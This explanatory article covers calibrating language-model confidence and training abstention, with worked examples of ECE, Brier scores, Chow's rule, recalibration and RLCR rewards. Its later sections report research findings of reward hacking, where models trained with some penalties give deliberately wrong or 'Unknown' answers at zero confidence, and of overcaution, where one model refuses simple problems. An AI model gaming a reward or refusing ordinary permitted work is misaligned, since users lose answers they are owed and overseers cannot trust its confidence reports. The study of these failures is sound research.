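# Calibrating a Model's Confidence and Teaching It to Abstain: Whether the Two Can Be Separated, and How Far Confidence Tracks Error

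## What calibration, ranking and abstention each measure

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, and some of its answers are wrong. Developers can warn the user in two ways. They can attach a *confidence* to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that the user reads as the probability that the answer is correct, or they can have the system *abstain*, or decline to answer. Such warnings matter most where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or law, and where another program acts on the answer before anyone reads it.

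Researchers disagree on how closely calibration and abstention are tied. Some leave the model as it is, correct its confidence afterwards using questions with known answers, and use a threshold outside the model to choose which answers to withhold (*selective answering*). Others train the model to report a confidence that matches its error rate. A third group trains the model itself to either answer or decline as it writes (*abstention training*). Part of the dispute is about measurement. A system's *reliability* is the fraction of its answers that are correct on the questions it faces. Confidence can differ from reliability in several ways, and a method that corrects one may not correct another.

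### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in four ways, since the model has no single built-in confidence score. *Token-probability confidence* is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, often corrected for length. *Verbal confidence* is how sure the model rates itself, in words or as a percentage, when prompted. *Agreement among samples* is how many answers mean the same thing when the model answers the same question several times with some randomness. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output, to predict whether the answer is correct.

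The four confidence scores often disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy verbal confidence, or the reverse, and that users normally see only the text. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared verbal confidence, sampling and probes on five small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. Raw verbal confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the probes, which predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer was correct. Any claim about a model's confidence therefore has to specify which score was used.

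### Calibration and ranking

Take a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and suppose its developers can choose between three scores.

- Score A attaches 0.6 to every answer.
- Score B attaches 0.9 to 500 answers, of which 450 are correct, and 0.3 to the other 500, of which 150 are correct.
- Score C divides the answers into the same two groups as B, but attaches 0.99 to the better group and 0.80 to the worse one.

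A score has good *calibration* if, among all the answers that carry a confidence of p, a share p is correct. Score A meets this definition, since 60% of the answers are right. So does B, with 90% right in one group and 30% in the other. C fails it badly. The usual measure of the failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

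ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A and B both have an ECE of 0. For C the gap is 0.09 in the upper group and 0.50 in the lower one, so its ECE is 0.295. C is overconfident because its confidence is above its accuracy in both groups.

ECE depends on how the evaluator bins the answers. Ghosh and colleagues computed it twice for the same 842 answers. With ten bins, ECE was 0.033 for verbal confidence and 0.034 for the probe. With fifteen bins, it was 0.037 for verbal confidence and 0.050 for the probe. A small difference in ECE is therefore weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than the other.

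A more serious weakness is that score A gets a perfect mark even though it doesn't help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one. Weather forecasters met this problem long ago. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is very well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. As Bröcker observed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse" in models that write software, because all the answers land in one bin.

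A lacks *ranking ability*, the capacity of a score to place correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half, so ranking at random scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

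Under score A, every correct answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. Under score B, 450 of the 600 correct answers are in the upper group and 350 of the 400 wrong answers are in the lower one. A randomly drawn correct answer therefore scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66, and ties with it with probability 0.31. Adding half the ties to the wins gives an AUROC of 0.81. Score C has the same AUROC as B because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. An evaluator who looked at AUROC alone would not notice that C assigns 0.80 to a group of answers that are mostly wrong.

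### The Brier score and its parts

The *Brier score* responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. If an answer is correct with probability p and carries confidence q, its expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *proper scoring rule*: nobody can improve the expected score by reporting something other than the true probability. ECE is not one, as score A shows.

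In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the answers by their confidence. Then

Brier score = calibration part − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. Forecasters call this term "reliability", though it doesn't measure how often the answers are right. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of correct answers and the overall share, so it grows as the confidence score better separates easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty is the overall share of correct answers times the share of wrong ones. It depends only on the model and the questions, so it is the same for every confidence score.

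In the example, the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Score A has a calibration part of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score is 0.24. Score B is also perfectly calibrated but has a resolution of 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.15. Score C has the same resolution as B but a calibration part of 0.129, so its Brier score is 0.279. C therefore has a worse Brier score than A, even though it carries the same information as B.

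Siegert's derivation also shows that the calibration part equals the amount by which the Brier score would fall if someone replaced each confidence with the share of correct answers in its group. For C, this means replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.80 with 0.3, which lowers the score from 0.279 to 0.15. This is a simple case of *recalibration*, which means fitting a map from raw scores to probabilities on labelled examples after training, without changing the model. The same procedure does not help A, because any map from 0.6 still gives every answer the same number. Zhu and Ebert make the general point for weather forecasts that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution.

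Scores close to A occur in practice. On their 842 answers, Ghosh and colleagues found that verbal confidence had the lowest ECE after they mapped it to probabilities. But its resolution was half that of agreement among samples (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The calibrated verbal scores stayed near the overall share of correct answers, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task they never exceeded 0.50. A developer who chose by ECE would have picked the score that sorted the answers worst. Sampling takes about ten times the computation, however, and the comparison covers only one family of models, with at most 7 billion parameters.

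### Coverage, risk and the price of an error

Two further quantities describe a system that may abstain. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the scheme that most later work follows. A classifier produces an answer, a separate function scores it, and the system releases the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold traces a *risk-coverage curve*. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their network mislabelled about 6.5% of images when it labelled all of them. Risk fell to 3.8% at 93% coverage and to 0.9% at 79% coverage.

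Such a curve shows why two methods need to be compared at *matched coverage*, where both answer the same share of questions. Otherwise the method that abstains more may look more accurate only because it skipped the hard questions.

B and C have the same curve. Either score can isolate the better 500 answers, which gives 10% risk at 50% coverage, and the risk at full coverage is 40%. With A, the system can only answer everything, answer nothing or pick answers at random, so the risk stays at 40%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare systems with the best possible curve, which comes from ranking every right answer above every wrong one. With that ranking, a model that is right 60% of the time makes no errors up to 60% coverage, and its risk is 25% at 80% coverage. They split a system's shortfall from this bound into several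 terms, one of which is the loss due purely to putting answers in the wrong order.

Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a score used to draw the curve needs to rank well but need not be a probability. Choosing where to operate on the curve depends on how harmful an error is, which the curve does not show.

The classical solution is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise patterns and published the analysis in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In the form now common for language models, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected payoff from giving it is

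p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds t and negative when p falls below it, so the system should answer only in the first case. At t = 0.5, an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains. The penalty rises to 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this scoring is Chow's original loss in different units, with a penalty of 1 − t for each abstention.

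In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call t the correctness threshold. They point out that an examiner can create the same incentive without penalties by awarding t points for an abstention and none for an error. Most public benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and deduct nothing for errors, which amounts to t = 0, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

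Averaged over all questions, the payoff equals coverage × (1 − risk − t)/(1 − t), so a system scores higher than it would by always abstaining only if the fraction of its released answers that are correct exceeds t. Suppose t = 0.75 for the model with the 1,000 questions, and the system applies Chow's rule directly to whichever score it has.

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.6 for all | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.99 and 0.80 |
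| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.295 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.279 |
| Coverage at t = 0.75 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Risk at t = 0.75 | none answered | 10% | 40% |
| Mean payoff at t = 0.75 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.60 |

With A, no answer reaches the 0.75 threshold, so the system abstains on every question. With B, it gives only the answers in the upper group, where 450 correct answers earn 450 points and 50 errors lose 150, for a mean of +0.30 per question. With C, both groups clear the threshold, so 600 correct answers earn 600 points and 400 errors lose 1,200, for a mean of −0.60.

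Recalibration turns C into B and raises the mean payoff by 0.90 points per question, but it leaves A's payoff at zero. A is still useful at t = 0.5, where the system is right to answer every question and gets a mean payoff of +0.20, compared with +0.40 for B. Because A assigns every question the same calibrated confidence, it can only help decide whether to answer the whole batch, not which questions to answer.

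C's loss comes from applying a rule that assumes accurate probabilities to an inaccurate one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors. For the same reason, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which studies an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries, calibrates the agent's confidence before applying any threshold. A developer who has labelled examples and a fixed penalty for errors can avoid the loss by setting C's cut-off to 0.9 by hand, and C then scores +0.30 too. A user who sees only the stated 0.80 and has to weigh it against a different penalty cannot do this.

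### How confidence and reliability come apart

Score C ranks answers well, but its values are wrong. How much harm this does depends on where the excess confidence lies, which ECE does not measure. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) averaged the payoff from Chow's rule over all values of t from 0 to 1. The average is s for a correct answer with confidence s and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, which falls without limit as s approaches 1. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE, 68% and 69%, and almost the same area under their risk-coverage curves. Llama's average payoff was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26 for Mistral's model, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1.

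Score A puts answers in the wrong order, and in worse cases errors carry more confidence than correct answers do. Recalibration can then produce a very low ECE and little other benefit. When Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama's confidence on SimpleQA, its ECE fell from 68% to 1.5% and its average payoff rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, and attaching a constant confidence of 0.194 to every answer yields 0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806), which is also about 0.02. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of the result for each of the other four models they recalibrated. On these questions, the corrected scores were roughly as useful as score A.

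The last possibility is that the confidence scores were right only for other questions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the questions used to fit or test a score and the questions met in use. If score B is applied to 1,000 harder questions, the group marked 0.9 might be right only 60% of the time. At t = 0.75 the system still releases those 500 answers, and its mean payoff falls from +0.30 to −0.30, with no change in the scores to reveal the problem. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They fitted two answer filters for the model Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them without refitting to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Averaged over the two thresholds they tested, both filters had a negative payoff on NQ-Open, so refusing every question would have done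 better.

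## The case for deciding outside the model, after training

In Chow's rule, the probability p depends on the model and the question, while the threshold t depends on the user. A student preparing for a quiz and a nurse checking a dose can ask the same model the same question and need different thresholds. People who favour deciding outside the model conclude that a developer should estimate p once, as well as possible, and let each user or application set t.

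The idea is older than language models. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommended training a classifier on the data as given and then computing the best decision from its probabilities and an explicit table of costs.

### One probability for every threshold

The table shows the benefit of this separation by comparing the mean payoff per question for three users under score B and under a policy tuned to t = 0.75. Score B comes from the example of 1,000 questions, and its values of 0.9 and 0.3 are accurate. The tuned policy always gives the better 500 answers and withholds the rest.

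| | t = 0.2 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score B with Chow's rule | +0.50 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Policy tuned to t = 0.75 | +0.44 | +0.30 | −0.50 |

The fixed policy withholds answers the first user would have wanted and gives the third user answers that are too risky. Score B suits all three users without any change to the model.

An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that serves many decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out that such a predictor removes the need to train a new model for each task and stays useful when the losses change. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), each user has their own utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the predicted probability.

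A theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra supports this division of labour. As *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) restates it, no adjustment to a perfectly calibrated score can improve its result under any proper scoring rule. A user who receives such scores therefore gains nothing by adjusting them, whatever the stakes. But the theorem only compares ways of using the same score, so it also holds for the uninformative score A.

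The result also requires exact calibration. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* proves that it fails for scores with a small *smooth calibration error*, a measure that treats nearly equal scores as nearly the same. Suppose a score gives 0.49 to answers that are all correct and 0.51 to an equal number that are all wrong. An evaluator who puts both groups in one bin finds an average confidence of 0.5, an accuracy of 0.5 and an ECE of 0. Yet a user with t = 0.5 would release every wrong answer and withhold every correct one.

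*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) studies a weaker guarantee for forecasts issued in sequence to unknown users. Over a long run, no user should do appreciably worse by trusting the forecasts than the best constant probability. This rules out harm at any threshold but guarantees little more than score A already provides.

Developers can reach any answer rate by setting a threshold outside the model, whereas a model trained to abstain has only one, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. When they retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. A developer could instead state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*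 (2026) found that models kept answering as penalties rose. It proposes applying the optimal decision rule outside the model, using the model's stated confidence and the known penalty.

### How recalibration works

All of this requires good probabilities, and raw scores are often poor ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 legal questions. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Withholding answers with confidence below 0.90 removed many of these errors, but finding that cut-off requires labelled data.

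The standard recalibration methods all fit their map from scores to probabilities on such data. The questions should not come from the model's training set. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, explains that models do better on examples they have trained on, so a map fitted to those examples would push probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

*Temperature scaling* applies when the model chooses from a fixed list of options, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. The model computes a raw number, or *logit*, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before this conversion. With two options whose logits are 3 apart, the leading one has a probability of 0.95. Setting T = 2 shrinks the gap to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest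 average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct option. The leading option never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The method assumes that a single correction suits every question.

*Platt scaling*, or logistic scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to a single raw score z:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Here a stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them up or down. The method assumes that accuracy rises with the score along an S-shaped curve. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it suits small samples and works best when the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answers were true, used the difference between the logits for "True" and "False" as z, and fitted a and b on 500 labelled questions. On new trivia questions,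 the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

*Histogram binning* replaces every score in a bin with the share of correct answers in that bin, as in the correction of score C. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It works if accuracy varies little within each bin and each bin holds enough examples. With 500 labelled answers split equally into ten bins, each share is calculated from 50 answers, and at 80% accuracy its standard error is nearly 6 percentage points.

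*Isotonic regression* also produces a step function, but it chooses the bin boundaries and values together. It finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error, so it assumes only that a higher score does not mean lower accuracy. This flexibility requires more data. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression matches or beats Platt scaling above about 1,000 examples. The documentation cites *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which measured how much data each method needs.

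*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared these methods on image and document classifiers. One network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%. Fitted on 5,000 held-out photographs, temperature scaling cut this to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A much more flexible method, with about 10,000 parameters, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out photographs. The methods may rank differently for language models, whose free-text answers do not come from a fixed list.

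### An isotonic map by hand

Take eight labelled answers, sorted by raw score, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Raw score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, describe the usual procedure. Each answer starts as its own block. Wherever a block has a higher value than the one to its right, the two merge and take their average, weighted by size.

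The answer at 0.62 has the value 1 and the next has 0, so they merge into a block with value 0.5. The answer at 0.78 has the value 0, which is below 0.5, so it joins the block and lowers its value to 1/3. Further up, the 1 at 0.90 and the 0 at 0.95 merge into a block with value 0.5. That is below the 1 at 0.84, so the answer at 0.84 joins the block and raises its value to 2/3. The values are now 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They never decrease, so the fit is complete.

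On these eight answers the Brier score falls from 0.31 to 0.17, but this overstates the improvement because the map was fitted to the same answers. The ends of the map show why the method needs more data. A future answer with a score of 0.98 would get a probability of 1 because a single answer with that score happened to be correct. The map also gives three different raw scores the same probability, so it loses their order.

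Labels are the main expense, and Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) avoid them in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They have the model answer each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers agree. They then fit an isotonic map from the model's raw confidence score to the probability of agreement. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. With enough calibration questions, the confidence provably matches the rate at which the model would repeat its answer. It matches accuracy only as far as that rate does, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time gets high confidence.

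### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A recalibrated probability is an estimate, and the methods above put no limit on its error. A second group skips the probability and chooses a score threshold with a guarantee on the error rate among released answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes one such method, CIC, which works with any score that tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The user picks the highest acceptable error rate, α, and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. The developer then tries a range of thresholds on a held-out set of labelled questions. For each one, CIC counts the released answers and the errors among them and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose bound is no higher than α, it keeps the one that releases the most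 answers. If none qualifies, it reports that the target cannot be met.

Suppose a threshold releases 200 answers, of which 8 are wrong, and δ is 0.05. The observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. The simpler of CIC's two bounds, Hoeffding's, adds a margin that depends only on δ and the number of answers n:

0.04 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = 0.04 + √(2.996 / 400) = 0.127

The *Clopper-Pearson* bound uses the binomial distribution directly. Here the bound is 7.1%, the true error rate at which the probability of 8 or fewer errors in 200 answers is exactly 5%. At higher error rates, that probability is lower. With a target of α = 10%, the threshold passes under Clopper-Pearson but fails under Hoeffding. With a target of 5%, it fails under both, even though the observed error rate is 4%. To certify 5% at that observed rate, a developer would need about 1,350 released answers with Clopper-Pearson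 and about 15,000 with Hoeffding.

These figures apply to one threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Dong and Shinnou divide δ by the number of thresholds in their proof. With 20 thresholds, the Clopper-Pearson bound for 8 errors in 200 rises from 7.1% to 9.6%. But their printed algorithm scans every observed score using the full δ. They justify this by *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests thresholds in a set order and must stop at the first failure. The printed algorithm continues after failures, so the proof does not cover it.

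Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models, splitting the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. Their score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answered them all. With a 5% target, the Clopper-Pearson version released 62% of the answers with an average error rate of 4.0%, while the Hoeffding version never found a threshold.

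Weaker models fared worse. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which Vicuna-13B errs 35% of the time, the Clopper-Pearson version found no threshold for a 5% target in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits how often the whole procedure yields a bad threshold. Runs without a threshold count as successes, so a threshold is not guaranteed to be safe once found.

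*COIN* (2025) applied the same bound before CIC did. *I-CALM* (2026) applied it to the verbal confidence of GPT-5 mini, choosing thresholds on 20% of the questions and checking them on the rest.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, guarantee a different quantity. Their score comes from sampling several answers and counting how many match the one to be released. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer that the system releases and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. They choose the lowest threshold for which

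(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of all calibration questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the 200 released answers came from 400 questions, the left side is 9/401, or 2.2%.

The added 1 is a much smaller safety margin than CIC's, for two reasons. First, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas CIC's holds for all but a fraction δ of them. Second, the bounded quantity is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which cannot increase as the threshold rises. The error rate among released answers can increase, if a stricter threshold removes correct answers. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% conformal target, although its risk is 50%.

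Both guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds if both are drawn at random from the same source. If users start asking other kinds of questions, the guarantees no longer apply, and the calculation does not detect the change.

A certified threshold also serves only one value of α, though a developer can find a threshold for another value from the same labels without retraining. It cannot fully replace a probability either, because a limit on average risk allows answers that are probably wrong to be released if enough of the others are correct. At t = 0.5, a user gains from any set of answers that is more than half correct, and might therefore ask for a risk of at most 50%. With score B, releasing everything meets that target, with a risk of 40% and a mean payoff of +0.20. Chow's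 rule would withhold the answers with a probability of 0.3 and double the mean payoff to +0.40.

### What the approach costs

Deciding outside the model requires correctly labelled questions. Terven and colleagues graded answers automatically by exact match with a reference, then reviewed a sample by hand. In that sample, 40 of the 62 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so this is not the grader's overall error rate, but a calibration map fitted to such labels would report too little confidence.

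Scoring an answer also takes extra computation. Asking the model whether its answer is true adds one query per question. Measuring semantic entropy means sampling several more answers and comparing them. A probe adds almost no computation per answer, but fitting it takes labelled answers and access to the model's internal activations.

Finally, a threshold can only withhold answers. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested systems that route support requests and counted an error as five times as costly as passing the request on. Thresholds fitted on labelled data lowered the total cost for all four trained classifiers. In seven set-ups with prompted language models, a fixed break-even rule passed every request on, which avoided costly errors but meant that the models answered none of the requests. Zhang and colleagues accept that selection does not improve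 the answers, and propose training the model for accuracy first and then choosing which answers to release.

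## The case for training a model to report calibrated confidence

Recalibration cannot help score A, which was 0.6 for every answer. The case for training is that a model might produce a better score to begin with if it learns to examine its own reasoning.

Lin, Hilton and Evans tried an early version in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), fine-tuning GPT-3 to state a confidence for a given question and answer, with its measured accuracy as the target. Most current work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues object that this scores a lucky guess the same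 as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same as an error. They propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) instead.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Under RLCR, the model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

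correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at that confidence, but only 0.01 at 0.1 confidence.

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer is right with probability p, that term averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, p is fixed and the reward peaks at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence accurately, an answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.49, and one with a 40% chance is worth 0.16.

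The correctness term is essential. Without it, the expected reward at q = p is −p(1 − p), which is 0 whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could then always get the same reward as for a certainly right answer by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

Log loss, another proper scoring rule, can bring this loophole back even with the correctness term in place. It charges −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The best confidence is still q = p, but the expected reward there becomes

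p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

With log loss, the expected reward at p = 0.4 is −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Trying to answer correctly and reporting honest confidence has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds about 0.65. The Brier score doesn't reward deliberate errors in this way, because its expected penalty, p(1 − p), is never larger than p, the expected gain from being right. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the biggest gap between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at the same stated confidence q. That gap never exceeds 1 for the Brier score, but for log loss it grows without limit as q approaches 0.

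They tested this on a toy task in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and can either predict the next draw or submit an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with log loss submitted the invalid answer nearly every time, with an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, their log-loss model did not collapse, though it was slightly less accurate than RLCR.

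### When models give up on hard questions

Collapse does occur on ordinary benchmarks. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a range of rewards. One of their datasets was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed some paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

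| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score or log loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward at q = p to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. As this predicts, the largest relative losses came on the hard questions. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty drove accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but made almost no difference on BigMath, another mathematics set.

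Training for accuracy first does not remove the danger. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for correctness and then for confidence alone. Its responses became much shorter, and it began to refuse simple problems. Given one vector exercise, it asked for more context and stated a confidence of 0.003.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, apart from added constants, every reward without this loophole is a weighted average of the payoffs in Chow's rule over the thresholds t. With the weight 2(1 − t), the average is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains a model as if it served users with every possible threshold, with more weight on users who tolerate more errors.

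Training with a reward that is free of the loophole can still produce a less accurate model. One such reward weights all thresholds equally, which makes it the same measure that Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used to compare Llama 3.3 with Mistral's model. On DeepMath-103K, training with it gave accuracy between 23% and 33%, depending on difficulty, compared with 39% to 53% for the correctness reward.

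### What RLCR improved

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both of the paragraphs needed to answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither. They then tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

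| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, classifier trained with log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, classifier trained with Brier score | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
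| Correctness reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the correctness reward gave almost all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Like score A, this confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so recalibration would lower the ECE but leave the AUROC at 0.50. RLCR spread the stated confidence over the whole range and raised the AUROC to 0.69. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

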